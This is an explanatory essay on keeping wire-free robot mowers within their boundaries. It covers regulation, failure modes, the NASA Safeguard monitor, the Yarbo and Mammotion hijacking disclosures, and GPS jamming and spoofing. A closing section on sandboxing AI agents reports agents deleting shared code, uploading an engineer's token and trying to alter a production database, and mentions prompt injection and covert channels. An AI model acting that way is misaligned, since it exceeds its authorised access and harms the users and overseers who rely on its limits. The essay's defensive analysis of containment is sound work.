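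Lawyers can argue over "self-evolving", because a mower's network normally stops learning before it leaves the factory. Intertek (2025) argues that the term still covers most machine-learning components, since their complex behaviour evolved during training and appears in use. Intertek sells testing services and would gain from that reading. Its reading is still better for safety, because a model that has stopped learning can mistake duckweed for lawn as easily as one that keeps learning. But the wording also allows a manufacturer to argue that a model is not self-evolving once it has stopped changing.

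The detector must also perform a safety function. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, so that systems used solely for convenience or automation don't count as safety components, but systems whose failure would endanger health and safety do. A camera that alone keeps the blades out of a playground should qualify under that test, even if the manufacturer describes it as a convenience that saves the owner from laying a wire.

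The same amendment, in force since 27 July 2026, took machinery out of the AI Act's detailed requirements for high-risk systems. The Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as training data, accuracy, record-keeping and the reporting of serious incidents. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from the French occupational-risk organisation EUROGIP, cautions that their effect will depend on what the Commission writes. It adds that no harmonised standards on AI exist yet under the Machinery Regulation. In the meantime, manufacturers may rely on standards made for the AI Act where these cover the same requirements. An assessor may therefore have to judge a grass detector mainly by general safety rules for over a year and a half.

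Some of those rules concern boundaries directly. CEMA's *The new machinery regulation is published*, a summary from the European farm machinery industry, says that an autonomous machine must travel safely in a defined working area, using either physical borders or obstacle detection. A fence would count as a border, but obstacle detection would not keep a mower off the neighbour's lawn, because grass is not an obstacle. For self-evolving machines, the manufacturer's risk assessment must also cover where the machine will move and what it will do after it goes on sale. The machine must store data on its safety software's decisions. After a mower leaves its area, that data could show an investigator that the camera system had correctly identified the neighbour's lawn as grass, with 98% confidence.

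The regulation also forbids a self-evolving control system from taking the machine beyond its defined task and movement space. The owner defines that space when a mower has a stored map. Nobody has defined it for a camera mower with no map, unless the space is all the grass the mower can reach, which would include the neighbour's lawn.

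## What happens when the boundary is lost or misplaced

Wires, geofences and learned boundaries can all fail with or without the mower detecting it. The table compares the main cases. A margin would reduce the distances in the last column.

| Failure | Can the mower detect it? | Response | Likely distance outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut wire or power cut | Yes, anywhere on the lawn | Stops | None, or under 1 m near the edge |
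| Wire joined wrongly after a cut, leaving the pond without a loop | No | Keeps mowing | Into the pond |
| Wire pegged in the wrong place | No | Turns at the wire | The size of the mistake, always at the same spot |
| Satellite signal lost | Yes | Stops, or continues by dead reckoning | None if it stops in time, otherwise up to about 1 m per 100 m driven |
| Wrong satellite position after a reflection | Usually not | Keeps mowing | Tens of centimetres, varying with time |
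| Reference station moved | Sometimes, when docking | Keeps mowing or alerts the owner | As far as the station moved |
| Camera or lidar position matched to the wrong place | Sometimes | Keeps mowing if the match seems good | 20 cm with an overgrown hedge, metres with look-alike places |
| No camera image | Yes | Should stop | None, or under 1 m near the edge |
| Same grass on both sides of a property line | No | Keeps mowing | As far as the grass continues |

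An owner can find and move a badly laid wire, but an error in the mower's satellite positioning may be gone before anyone checks.

### Permission that expires

Many push mowers have a bar on the handle that the user must hold down to keep the blades turning, so nobody has to reach for a switch in an emergency. Engineers apply the same principle to machines without an operator by using a heartbeat, a signal that must keep arriving or the machine stops. A machine that runs until it receives a stop signal is less safe, because the part that should send the signal may be the one that has broken.

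A boundary wire's signal works as a heartbeat if the mower is allowed to move only while it receives the wire's field, wherever it is on the lawn. But the field shows only that current is flowing in the loop, so the mower is still allowed to move even if a bad repair has left no boundary around the pond.

The permission also needs an expiry time. If it lasts T seconds, a mower with speed v and stopping distance s can travel v × T + s after the last signal. For a mower that moves at 0.4 metres per second and needs 15 centimetres to stop, T can be at most about 2.1 seconds to stay within the safety standard's limit of 1 metre. Drones have more room, so they can allow a longer time. *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities* (Ancel, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes a series of test flights in which a drone's autopilot counted as failed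 only after its heartbeat had been missing for more than 10 seconds. At 0.4 metres per second, a mower would travel 4 metres in that time.

A satellite receiver also delivers a steady stream of positions, but the stream shows only that the receiver is working. To match the wire's heartbeat, the software must check each position before it renews the permission to move. Ancel and colleagues set failure levels of 6 satellites and 10 metres of position uncertainty, at which their system recommended landing immediately. Those levels would be too loose for a lawn. Without RTK correction, the small robot in *Emergent Control of Ant Learning Walks in a Mobile Robot* averaged 21 satellites and an accuracy of 1.5 metres, so it would have passed both checks.

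A mower needs a stricter check, such as comparing the protection level with the distance to the edge. Its software can also reject satellite positions, or matches to a camera or lidar map, that contradict the wheel count, but this check weakens after a gap in reception. With drift of 1%, the wheel count may be off by 10 centimetres after 10 metres without reception, so a satellite position that is wrong by 8 centimetres would pass.

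### Stopping or continuing under trees

A fail-safe mower stops when it loses its position, while a fail-operational one keeps working, usually with reduced performance. A manufacturer has to choose which of these its mower will do under trees, where satellite signals often drop out.

A stopped mower makes work for its owner. Demmelhuber's *Kurzanleitung Kress RTKn Rasenroboter* (2025), a German dealer's guide to satellite-guided Kress mowers, gives the same procedure for a mower that has lost its RTK signal, got stuck or ended up outside its boundary. The owner photographs the mower, sends the picture to the dealer, moves the mower to an open part of the lawn and restarts it. If the owner arrives after more than about 20 minutes, the mower will have switched itself off, and the owner must also turn it on and enter a code. The mower doesn't learn from the fault, so the dealer uses the photograph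 to correct the map.

Yarbo lists complaints about both choices on the same page. Some users couldn't start a job under tree canopies or eaves, and others had robots that drifted into flower beds. Yarbo's improved dead reckoning should help with the first complaint, but the robot's position error still grows with every metre it drives without a fix, which leaves less margin at the boundary.

The extra margin a mower needs under a tree depends on its route. If the canopy covers 6 by 6 metres and the mower cuts strips 20 centimetres wide, it has to drive 180 metres to cut the grass underneath. If it stays under the tree throughout, drift of 1% of the distance driven adds up to 1.8 metres. If every strip begins and ends in the open, where the receiver can get a new fix, the drift is only 6 centimetres per strip.

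The second route needs 30 new fixes, each at the edge of a canopy, where a wrong fix is more likely than in the open. If one in 10,000 of these fixes were wrong and the mower cut this patch 100 times a season, it would get a wrong fix about once in three seasons. By continuing after a signal loss that it could detect, the mower takes on a small chance of an error that it can't detect.

A fixed limit on how far a mower can drive without satellite positioning is a crude way to manage drift, because half a metre of drift is harmless in the middle of a large lawn but may be too much beside a pond. If the mower instead kept a margin from the boundary that grew with the drift, it would finish most strips in the middle of the lawn and stop early near the water.

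It is unclear whether the safety standard allows a mower to continue on dead reckoning after it loses its satellite signal. CENELEC limits travel after the loss of "any signal that is required to recognize the working area". On a strict reading, the satellite signal is required because a geofence is only a list of coordinates, and the mower needs satellites to locate them on the ground. The mower must then stop within a metre of losing the signal. On a looser reading, the signal isn't required while dead reckoning still gives a usable position.

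The looser reading has some support in the text, which lets a mower resume once it "regains recognition of the working area". That condition depends on recognising the area, whichever signal makes that possible. But this reading lets the manufacturer decide when recognition ends. A reasonable test would be whether the largest possible error still fits inside the margin. Under either reading, the mower may not cross the boundary by more than its own length. A 60-centimetre mower that drives 100 metres with 1% drift could be a metre off and break that limit, even if the satellite signal wasn't "required".

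### When stopping is dangerous

A stopped mower is safe on a lawn but not on a road, where a cyclist may not see it at night. Suppose a mower, with its blades off, takes 7.5 seconds to cross a shared driveway 3 metres wide to reach a second lawn. If it loses its position a third of the way across and stops within a metre, it stays on the driveway. Driving the remaining 2 metres using wheel rotations to measure distance would add only about 2 centimetres of error. Finishing the crossing is safer, although the strict reading of the standard forbids it. The mower can reduce the risk by checking its position and the age of its corrections before crossing.

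Finding the way back is harder if an undetected position error has already taken the mower onto a public road. Its software may still show it on the lawn, and a route home calculated from that position could lead further into the traffic.

The drone system avoided a similar problem. Ancel and colleagues had it land at once if it lost its navigation signal, fly to an assigned landing place if it lost its radio link, and hover if an obstacle was nearby. It could fly to the landing place only if the autopilot reported healthy navigation, because a fallback doesn't work if it depends on the part that has failed.

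Some vehicles, such as jets in flight, can't stop at a boundary. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes a system on an F-16 test jet that took control when the pilot flew towards a geofence, rolled the aircraft until it flew parallel to the fence, and returned control once the pilot turned away. The jet stayed inside the geofence in each test, though the measured load on the aircraft sometimes slightly exceeded its limits. The system needs a correct position and working flight controls throughout. A mower can usually stop by cutting its power, so a simple monitor is more practical for it.

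### Two sensors and one cause

Manufacturers often combine satellite positioning, cameras and lidar. Whether this improves containment depends on how the mower uses them. The Worx mower that Duncton tested locates itself by satellite in the open and by camera under trees. This lets it work in more places, but if it relies on only one sensor in each place, the other gives no protection if that one fails.

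Suppose instead that two boundary checks run all the time, either can stop the mower, and each is wrong for one hour in 1,000. If their failures are independent, both are wrong at the same time for one hour in a million. A mower that works 600 hours a season would take about 1,700 seasons to work a million hours.

Now suppose that a tenth of each check's failures have a cause that also makes the other fail. If p is the share of hours in which one check is wrong and β is the share of its failures that have a common cause, both are wrong for about

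β × p + ((1 − β) × p)²

of the time. With p = 0.001 and β = 0.1, that is one hour in 10,000, or one in about 17 seasons. Nearly all of it comes from the first term, so a third sensor with the same weakness would hardly help. Reducing β to 0.01 would make simultaneous failures about nine times rarer.

The longer failures last, the more often both checks are wrong at the same time, even if the failures have no common cause. If nobody notices a silent failure for ten hours instead of one, each check is wrong 1% of the time and both are wrong for one hour in 10,000.

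In a garden, a single problem can easily affect several of the mower's sensors or checks at once. A tree blocks satellite signals and casts shadows that confuse a camera. Rain makes the wheels slip and leaves drops on the lens. A growing hedge can weaken satellite reception and shift the position that a lidar calculates. A faulty software update may affect every check that runs on the same processor.

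Comparing satellite and camera positions also can't reveal that the owner recorded the boundary wrongly, however closely the two agree. If a mower draws its map from camera images and mistakes a mossy path for lawn on the first drive, the path ends up inside the geofence, so the geofence can't correct the camera's mistake later.

Two identical GPS receivers can both give inaccurate positions because of where their antennas are mounted. Geuther, Glaab and colleagues (2020) report in *Safeguard with Autonomous Navigation Demonstration Technical Closeout Report* that they first mounted both of a drone's GPS antennas on a low tray. The position error fell sharply when they moved the antennas to the upper deck, which had a clear view of the sky.

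### A monitor that can only stop the vehicle

Those antennas belonged to Safeguard, a geofence monitor that NASA's Langley Research Center developed for drones. In most commercial drones, the geofence runs on the same processor as the autopilot and uses the same sensors, so one fault can disable both. *SAFEGUARD*, by Dill, Young and Hayhurst, describes a separate unit with its own processor, power supply and positioning system. It needs no data from the rest of the drone during flight, and its outputs are optically isolated so that no signal can enter through them.

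Safeguard calculates the greatest distance, ε, that the drone could still travel after losing power, and places a termination line that far inside the boundary. A warning line lies further in, at a distance of ρ × ε from the boundary, where ρ is a number greater than 1 that the operator chooses. Both lines move as the drone's speed and height change. Safeguard doesn't steer the drone, but at the warning line it alerts the autopilot, which can turn the drone round. If the drone still reaches the termination line, Safeguard triggers a separate mechanism that ends the flight.

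Safeguard also follows the heartbeat principle. Both outputs start in the "violation" state and change to "compliant" only when the unit has enough evidence that the drone is where it should be. In the version that Geuther and colleagues tested, Safeguard ended the flight if either of its two GPS sources failed or if they disagreed too much. Comparing them can reveal a faulty receiver, but a wall may cause the same error in both. The designers therefore provided for a second positioning system that didn't use satellites, for places with poor GPS reception, and tested one that used radio transmitters on the ground.

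A simple monitor such as Safeguard is easier to verify than a whole autopilot. Safeguard uses two mathematical methods to decide whether a point is inside a polygon. *UAS Autonomous Hazard Mitigation through Assured Compliance with Conformance Criteria* reports that the team proved many of the underlying functions correct for exact numbers. Computers round numbers, so the team also tested the code on 500 polygons with 200 points each. Where the code and the exact calculation disagreed, they checked that the point lay very close to an edge. They say a complete proof remains out of reach.

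*SAFEGUARD*, by Young, Dill and colleagues, reports good results from the first flights. The team flew a drone back and forth across a rectangular boundary with the monitor's outputs disconnected, and found no false alarms or missed detections. In another test, the drone flew at 8 metres per second towards a no-fly zone above a road junction, and Safeguard's warnings made it turn back three times. The team then simulated a failed autopilot that ignored the warnings, and Safeguard made the drone land before it reached the zone.

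Geuther and colleagues went further and had Safeguard cut the power. They made 48 flights totaling 4 hours. In eight, Safeguard's signal switched on a light or cut a spare wire. In two others, an explosive cutter severed the cable to the motors.

In the first of those two, the team meant to fly the drone at the boundary, but it suddenly climbed when the pilot switched to automatic flight. Its autopilot began an emergency landing without holding position, and the wind carried the drone towards a different side of the area. The pilot tried to regain control. Safeguard cut the power, and the drone fell inside the boundary, as far as the team could tell from its path and photographs. The autopilot's own fail-safe had let the drone drift towards the edge, which is a good argument for a separate monitor.

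The second drone flew towards the boundary as planned and travelled about 15 metres horizontally while falling. For later flights, the team proposed adding 10 metres to the calculated stopping distance to allow for wind.

These tests show that the design works, but ten terminations are too few to show how often it would fail. Even if all ten count as successes, they show with 95% confidence only that Safeguard fails in fewer than about 26% of emergencies. Ancel and colleagues gained experience with other hazards by using Safeguard as one of several monitors in 115 flights between 2021 and 2023, over an empty test range with virtual buildings and crowds. Their system sent its emergency commands through the autopilot, and they acknowledge that a full version would need an independent controller in case the autopilot failed.

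### A monitor for a mower

A mower should be easier to stop than a drone. It needs perhaps 15 centimetres to stop on dry ground, and a false alarm just leaves it standing on the grass. Dill and colleagues hoped to shrink Safeguard to about 2.5 by 5 by 7.5 centimetres and 230 grams, which would fit easily in most mowers.

The monitor would need its own processor and a switch that cuts power to the wheels and blades. On the drone, the explosive cutter needed a current to fire, so a flat battery in the termination unit could have left the motors running. Geuther and colleagues had considered a relay, but one that could carry the drone's motor current would have been large, heavy and hot. Weight matters much less on a mower, so its designer could use a relay that needs power to stay closed and wheel brakes that need power to release. The mower would then stop if the monitor lost power.

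The monitor's position source is the harder problem. A second satellite receiver could be misled by the same wall. A small wire loop around the pond, detected by a separate coil on the mower, would fail for different reasons. But the loop's signal would be too weak to reach the whole lawn, so the mower couldn't tell a dead loop from one that was out of range. To fix this, the loop's power unit could measure the current and send the mower regular radio messages as long as current was flowing. The mower would stop if the messages stopped, whether because the loop had broken or the radio link had failed.

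The boundary data must also be right. Dill and colleagues list missing or incorrect survey data among Safeguard's hazards and rely on aviation standards to prevent such errors. A homeowner has no comparable standards to follow. If the monitor copies the map the owner recorded with a phone, it also copies any mistakes in it. The owner could at least mark the pond separately, preferably on another day, and have the software compare the two recordings.

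### Is containment weaker without the wire?

The argument against wire-free mowers is that containment is weaker without the wire, because wire failures are detectable, maps and models can fail undetected, and an undetected failure is worse.

The claim that boundary wires fail safely is mostly right. A mower that needs a constant signal stops when the cable breaks or the power fails, and these are the failures that happen by themselves. But a misplaced wire, like a misplaced geofence, triggers no alarm, and a bad repair can remove the boundary around a pond without triggering one either.

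Maps and models can fail undetected. Reflections, moved stations and false matches can put a mower on the wrong side of the boundary while its software reports a good position. A grass detector can correctly identify grass and still let the mower onto the neighbour's lawn.

Undetected failures are usually worse than detected ones, because the mower can't respond to them. But the harm also depends on the size of the error. An undetected error of 5 centimetres does no harm if the margin allows for 10, and a mower that detects it has crossed the wire on a wet bank may still slide into the road.

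Even if all three claims were true, the conclusion wouldn't follow, because none of them concerns how often each failure happens. Suppose one wire in 20 lies so badly that the mower escapes once, after which the owner moves the wire. That averages 0.05 escapes per mower over ten seasons. If a geofence mower escapes because of a position error once in 100 seasons, it averages 0.1 escapes over the same period, and the wire is better. If it escapes once in 1,000 seasons, the average is 0.01 and the geofence is better, provided its owner recorded the boundary correctly. Manufacturers have not published the counts needed to make this comparison.

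A geofence also lets the software set a different margin for each hazard. It can keep the mower 2 metres from a pond and 20 centimetres from a flower bed, and increase both distances when reception is poor. An owner can lay a wire 2 metres from the pond too, but can't move it every time the grass gets wet. Adjustable margins are an advantage as long as they are larger than the error in the mower's estimated position.

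Without a boundary wire, the owner can be less sure that the mower will stay inside, even if it escapes no more often. With a wire, the owner can walk round the lawn, see where the boundary lies and watch the mower turn there. That check stays valid until somebody moves the wire or the ground becomes slippery. With a geofence, the same check is valid only for that day's satellite reception. A camera mower without a map offers no assurance where the lawn meets the neighbour's grass.

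On an open lawn with a metre of spare grass at every edge, that loss hardly matters, and a good satellite-guided mower may stay inside as reliably as a wired one. Beside a pond with a house wall next to it, the wire is still the better choice. Toro's rules support this, since they allow a boundary wire where there isn't room for 8 metres between the geofence and the water.

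## Who can change the boundary

A mower that follows its boundary to the centimetre will still drive into the road if somebody has redrawn the boundary to include the road. Who may move the boundary, and who may drive the mower regardless of it, are therefore separate questions from how accurately the mower follows it.

Anyone who can get into the garden with a spade can move a boundary wire, but doing so leaves marks in the turf and affects only one lawn. A geofence can be moved remotely by its owner or anyone else who has the login. Some dealers, such as the German Kress dealer, also correct their customers' maps. The manufacturer can alter the map through its cloud service, or change how the mower interprets the map by updating the mower's built-in software. The European safety standard requires a restart procedure after a change to a stored area, but that requirement doesn't determine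 who may make the change.

If an intruder needs ten minutes to re-lay a wire, doing this in 11,000 gardens would take 76 days without a break, not counting travel. Someone who controlled a manufacturer's servers might change 11,000 stored maps in an afternoon.

### The Yarbo disclosure

In May 2026 Andreas Makris, a security researcher, showed that he could take control of Yarbo's yard robots over the internet. In *A hacker ran me over with a robot lawn mower*, Hollister (2026) describes lying down in an American garden to test whether obstacle avoidance would stop a machine of about 90 kilograms that Makris was steering towards him from Germany. The robot didn't stop, and it had climbed onto his chest before Makris moved it away. The blades were not spinning, and the robot was in reverse so that its tracks would reach Hollister first. Makris also took over a robot that was mowing a field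 in New York State and turned it with an on-screen joystick.

Each robot kept a connection open to the company's servers, which let engineers log in to diagnose faults. Every robot had the same password for its root account, which has full control over the computer. According to AHA!'s *CVE-2026-7413* (2026), published by the group through which Makris disclosed the flaws, owners couldn't switch off the remote access in the settings, and it survived a factory reset. The Australian Computer Society (ACS) reported that if an owner changed the password, the next firmware update restored the old one. Makris says a remote command could release the emergency stop after somebody had pressed it.

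A second researcher, Markus Lassfolk of the security company Truesec, reported related flaws to the American cybersecurity agency CISA. CISA's advisory, *Yarbo Android/iOS Mobile Application and Cloud Infrastructure* (2026), explains that the phone app contained the same login details for all users. The server also didn't check whether the person sending a command owned the robot. Removing the shared login alone would not have been enough, because a stranger with any valid login could still have reached the whole fleet. CISA knew of no attacks that used these flaws.

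Robot vacuum cleaners have had a similar problem. In *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands*, James (2026) reports that a certificate stolen from one Shark vacuum gave control of others in the same cloud region and exposed their stored maps of people's homes. The server must check what a device may do even after a certificate has proved which device is connecting.

Reports differ on how many Yarbo robots Makris could reach. Hollister gives over 11,000 worldwide, with about 5,400 on a map of the United States and Europe. *Yarbo's robot mower* (2026), a summary by the security company Kaspersky, gives 6,000 as the number Makris was tracking when he published his findings. TechSpot also puts the total at around 11,000 but places roughly 5,000 in the United States alone. It says the access covered connected robots with recent firmware, so the count would change as owners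 switched their machines on and updated them. The 6,000 figure is probably an earlier or narrower count, and both totals are of robots within reach, not robots that anyone attacked.

### Yarbo's reply

Makris first contacted Yarbo on 12 April. The company assured him that his robot was secure and under his exclusive control, and he published on 7 May without waiting for a fix. That put owners at some risk, since other people could now look for the same flaws. But Yarbo had dismissed his warning, and it changed its position the day after he published.

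In its reply, Yarbo (2026) accepted the core findings and apologised. The company had temporarily closed the remote connections and reset the root passwords, and it promised separate credentials for each robot. Owners could keep strangers out by leaving their robots offline, without losing the warranty, but the faulty software would remain until they briefly reconnected to receive the security update.

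Yarbo still planned to keep remote access for authorised staff, with the owner's consent. Hollister (2026) objected in *Here is Yarbo's promise to fix the robot mower* that the company had already falsely claimed that only authorised employees could get in. According to Kaspersky, Yarbo later agreed to make remote access strictly opt-in, installed only if the owner wants it.

Yarbo said in its first progress update that it had revoked the old shared credentials for remote access. After a second round of fixes, it reported that each robot had its own certificate and that users could command only robots they owned or had permission to use. If the restriction works as Yarbo says, it addresses the missing check that CISA described. In July, Kaspersky still considered it unclear whether Yarbo had fixed everything.

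### Driving past the boundary or redrawing it

In the Yarbo demonstration, Makris bypassed the boundary by driving the robot directly, not by editing its map. Root access would probably have let him edit the map too, since the root account can normally change any file on the computer.

Four months later, researchers disclosed 14 flaws in the online services of Mammotion, another maker of wire-free mowers. *Des tondeuses Mammotion pouvaient être piratées à distance* (Olivier, 2026) reports that some flaws exposed personal data and others let an attacker take control of a machine remotely. An attacker could have retrieved about 337,000 accounts, though this doesn't mean they could have controlled that many mowers. The reported danger to containment was again remote control, not an edited boundary. But Olivier also describes a mower changing owner without leaving the garden. If the new "owner"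 gets an owner's usual rights, they can also redraw the map.

An edited map could do more lasting harm than remote driving. A remote driver has to stay connected and steer, and the owner may notice the mower suddenly leaving its usual route. A mower with an edited map crosses the old boundary every time it cuts that part of the lawn, and its software logs the work as normal. The checks on satellite reception and drift would not raise an alarm, because the mower's position reading is correct and falls inside the stored boundary.

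Flaws like these also limit what a count of boundary crossings can show. If 300 mowers finish a season without crossing, a tester can be confident that accidental escapes are rare. But if all 300 share a password, one person could drive them all across the boundary the next morning. Reflections and wet grass can cause failures whether or not a trial is running, but an attacker can wait until it is over.

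### Jamming and spoofing

An attacker can also interfere with the mower's positioning without changing the map. Jamming drowns out the satellite signals with radio noise. It takes little power because a GPS signal is only about 10⁻¹⁶ watts when it reaches the ground. In open air, the signal from a 10-milliwatt transmitter 100 metres away would be more than a million times as strong.

A jammed mower loses its positioning signal, as it would under a tree. If it stops when it loses its position, it stays on the lawn, so a jammer can interrupt mowing along a whole street without making any of these mowers cross their boundaries. The risk is with mowers that continue by dead reckoning, because they can drift over the edge.

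Spoofing replaces the satellite signals with false ones, so the receiver calculates a position chosen by the attacker and reports no error. In 2013 Todd Humphreys and his team from the University of Texas at Austin tried it on a 65-metre yacht in the Mediterranean, with the owner's consent. They turned the yacht off its course without setting off an alarm on the bridge, while the crew's instruments showed it on its planned line. The experiment shows how spoofing works but doesn't measure how a mower would respond, since a mower can compare its position with the turning of its wheels.

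That comparison would catch a sudden jump of a metre, but a slow shift is harder to detect. If the check tolerates a 1% difference to allow for slipping wheels, the false position of a mower travelling at 0.4 metres per second can drift sideways by 4 millimetres every second undetected, or a metre in 250 seconds. If the software keeps resetting the wheel count to the latest satellite position, each new comparison stays within the tolerance. A lidar map or a camera would provide a reference that false satellite signals can't shift.

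RTK makes spoofing harder but not impossible. If one false transmitter reaches both the mower and its reference station, the difference between their measurements no longer depends on where the mower is, and the mower appears to be at the station however far it drives. The wheel count would immediately show that the mower had moved. If the false signals reach only the mower, the station's corrections may not match the errors in those signals. The receiver may then fail to get a fixed solution, which a cautiously designed mower treats as a signal loss. Europe's Galileo satellites now sign their navigation data so receivers can reject forged messages, but an attacker can still record genuine signals and rebroadcast them with a delay.

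Both attacks need a transmitter within radio range, so they can affect a neighbourhood but not a fleet spread over several continents. Corrections sent over the internet reach much farther. Someone who falsified the station's coordinates in a shared correction service could shift the geofence of every mower that relied on it, as if the station had moved.

### False signals for a wired mower

A wired mower is vulnerable to a similar attack because it responds to a magnetic field regardless of its source. Cutting the current is equivalent to jamming and stops the mower.

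An attacker could spoof the boundary by producing a false "inside" signal beyond the wire. To hide the boundary completely, the false field must be stronger than the genuine one all the way across. With 150 milliamperes in the wire and the mower's coil 10 centimetres above it, the genuine "outside" field peaks at 0.15 microtesla, more than ten times the field in the middle of an average garden. A weaker false field would shift the line a little and leave a strip where the mower still turns round. The false signal must also carry the right code and be synchronised with the real one, or the mower will probably stop.

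Distance makes this attack much harder because, beyond a few metres, the field of a compact coil falls with the cube of the distance. An attacker 100 metres away would need 1,000 times the current of one 10 metres away. Anyone close enough to do it easily could also climb the fence and move the wire. The attack ends when the coil is switched off or carried away, and the real wire is still in the right place.

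### When the manufacturer moves the line

The people who change a boundary may be entitled to do so. For about a decade, the Chinese drone maker DJI enforced no-fly zones through its software. Near a major airport, for example, a pilot could not take off until DJI unlocked the zone. DJI ended this in the United States in January 2025. Its apps began showing the Federal Aviation Administration's zones, and the former no-fly zones became warnings that a pilot can dismiss and fly on.

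DJI argued that the change returned control to pilots, who bear the final responsibility under aviation rules. The FAA had never required the company to block flights, and DJI had already made the same change in Britain and several EU countries in 2024. Brendan Schulman, a former head of policy at DJI, called it a remarkable shift in safety strategy. He warned that it could have an enormous effect on pilots who knew little about airspace restrictions, and said there was substantial evidence that automatic geofencing had made aviation safer. A drone's collision with a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles only days before made the criticism sharper.

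DJI reasonably argued that pilots with official permission, such as fire crews, no longer had to unlock a zone in an emergency. That argument wouldn't work for a robot mower, because a warning is useful only if someone is there to act on it, and an owner at work cannot stop a mower that has just entered a flower bed.

The change also shows how little control customers have over a limit that the manufacturer's software enforces. The drones themselves stayed the same, and DJI announced its decision. A mower manufacturer could make a smaller change that attracts less attention, such as reducing the margin beside ponds after complaints about uncut grass. The map would look the same, so an owner who had watched the mower turn at the pond would have to check it again after the update.

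### Is the network the real weakness?

A defender of geofences could reply that the weakness in these cases is the network connection. Makris needed only access to the robots' motors, whether or not the robots stored a boundary. Many wired mowers also have apps and receive updates, and a hijacker who can command the wheels directly can drive one over its wire, because the wire carries a signal but doesn't physically block the mower. Nobody in another country can edit a geofence stored in a mower with no network connection.

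The reply is mostly right about what to blame. A wired mower with a shared root password would be far easier to hijack than an offline mower with a geofence. But the wire still has one advantage. A hijacker can make the mower ignore the wire but cannot move it, so once the manufacturer has restored clean software, the boundary is where the owner laid it. After an attack on a mower with a geofence, someone also has to check the map.

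Staying offline also has limits. The mower still depends on satellite signals, which a nearby attacker can jam or spoof, and most owners draw the map with a phone, which needs at least a short-range connection. According to an entry in GCVE, a public database of security flaws, Ecovacs mowers and vacuums used one fixed secret key for their Bluetooth messages, so an attacker within Bluetooth range could control any robot that used that key. Such an attacker has to visit each garden, as someone moving a wire would, but leaves no marks in the turf.

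### Keeping control in the garden

A digital signature on the map would stop a stranger from replacing the stored boundary, because the mower can check the signature and only the holder of a secret key can produce it. If the manufacturer's server can sign maps for every mower, an intruder on that server can sign false ones for the whole fleet. If each owner's phone holds a separate key instead, an intruder who steals one key can change the boundary of only one garden. The mower should also reject maps older than its current one, or an attacker could restore a genuine map that includes ground where the owner has since dug a pond.

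A signed map can still have the pond inside the boundary, because the signature only proves who approved it. Signing also doesn't protect an owner whose phone has been stolen. The mower could therefore treat reductions and enlargements differently. It could accept a smaller working area sent from anywhere, as long as the new area lies entirely inside the old one, because the worst result is uncut grass. To enlarge the area, someone would have to press a button on the machine. The mower should also require the button press for a smaller margin or new coordinates for the reference station, since both can move the real limit outwards. The same rule should apply to changes made by the mower's own software, such as Sunseeker's function for optimising the boundary. Designers of AI agents similarly have to decide whether an agent may alter its own limits.

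None of this stops someone from driving the mower directly, because direct driving doesn't use the map. The safety standard lets a mower work further outside its area when a person is controlling it by hand, which makes sense only if that person can see the mower. A manufacturer could accept driving commands only over a short-range link, with a separate key for each machine, and check every other movement against the boundary, whoever ordered it. The check would have to run on a separate processor that the connected computer cannot reprogram. Otherwise, someone with root access to that computer could switch the check off. NASA's Safeguard system uses a similar separation on drones.

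The emergency stop needs the same independence. If the button only signals the software to stop the mower, other software can restart it, as Makris says he could do. If the button physically cuts power to the wheels and blades and has to be released by hand, even an attacker with the root password couldn't restart the mower remotely. Such a button would be of little use to someone already pinned under the tracks, and it helps only when a person is near enough to reach it.

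## How deployed AI agents are kept to permitted domains

An AI agent works through a task one action at a time. An AI model reads the request and proposes an action, such as running a command or opening a file. The surrounding software carries out the action and returns the result, and the model proposes the next one. This can go on for thousands of actions with nobody watching.

An AI agent's permitted domain is the systems, data and credentials that someone has authorised it to use, and the actions they have authorised it to take. It can leave that domain while still running on the same computer, for example by using a password or access key without authorisation.

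*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, lists incidents from the company's own log. Claude Code is its programming agent. One agent misread an instruction and deleted shared copies of code. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to alter a production database, which serves real customers. Anthropic attributes all three to overeagerness, meaning the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user intended. An agent may also mistake a shared resource for its own, or follow hostile instructions hidden in a file or web page (prompt injection).

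Suppose a company keeps its customers' orders in a production database and tries out new software on a separate test database. An employee asks an agent to delete leftover tables from the test database. The agent could delete a table that a colleague still needs, or connect to the production database and delete real orders. Developers can set limits on the agent in the operating system, in written rules or in a trained model, much as mower makers choose between a wire, a geofence and a learned boundary.

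### Isolation and withheld credentials

A program can open a file or a network connection only through the operating system, which can refuse the request. A sandbox is a restricted environment in which the operating system gives an agent, and any program the agent starts, access only to certain folders and network addresses. The operating system enforces these limits regardless of the agent's reasons for requesting access.

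Claude Code's sandbox restricts both files and network connections, and Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that neither restriction is enough alone. An agent with free network access could send out a secret key it had read, and one with free access to files could undo the network restriction. Connections pass through a proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox that checks their destinations. In the web version, the user's login for the code repository also stays outside the sandbox. The proxy checks each request before attaching the login, so the agent can use it for approved purposes without holding it.

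For the database task, the sandbox would allow a connection only to the test database, and the company would issue a password that works only there. If the agent tried to tidy the production database too, the operating system would refuse the connection. If an administrator had allowed that connection by mistake, the production database would still reject the password. But neither limit would protect the colleague's table, which is inside the test database. A read-only password would protect it, but would also prevent the agent from tidying anything.

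A stronger form of isolation runs the agent's code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes this arrangement for Cowork, an agent for office work whose users may not be able to judge a technical command. The virtual machine can reach only the folders the user has shared. But an outside report showed that data could leave through a destination on the approved list. Cowork needed access to that destination, and the sandbox had worked as designed. Anthropic now treats approving a destination as permitting everything that can be done there.

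Computer scientists have worked on this problem since at least 1973, when Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* defined confinement as running a program so that it cannot pass information to any program except the one that called it. The simplest solution is total isolation, where the confined program may not call any other. Campbell calls this impractical in his lecture slides, *The Confinement Problem*. The alternative is to let the program call only programs that are also confined or that the owner trusts. If a company's test database automatically copied its changes to the production database, an agent with access only to the test database could delete real orders.

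Lampson also recognised covert channels, which are side effects that carry information though they weren't designed to, such as a program's effect on how busy the computer is. Lampson warned that when confinement fails and a service leaks a customer's data, there is generally no sign of it.

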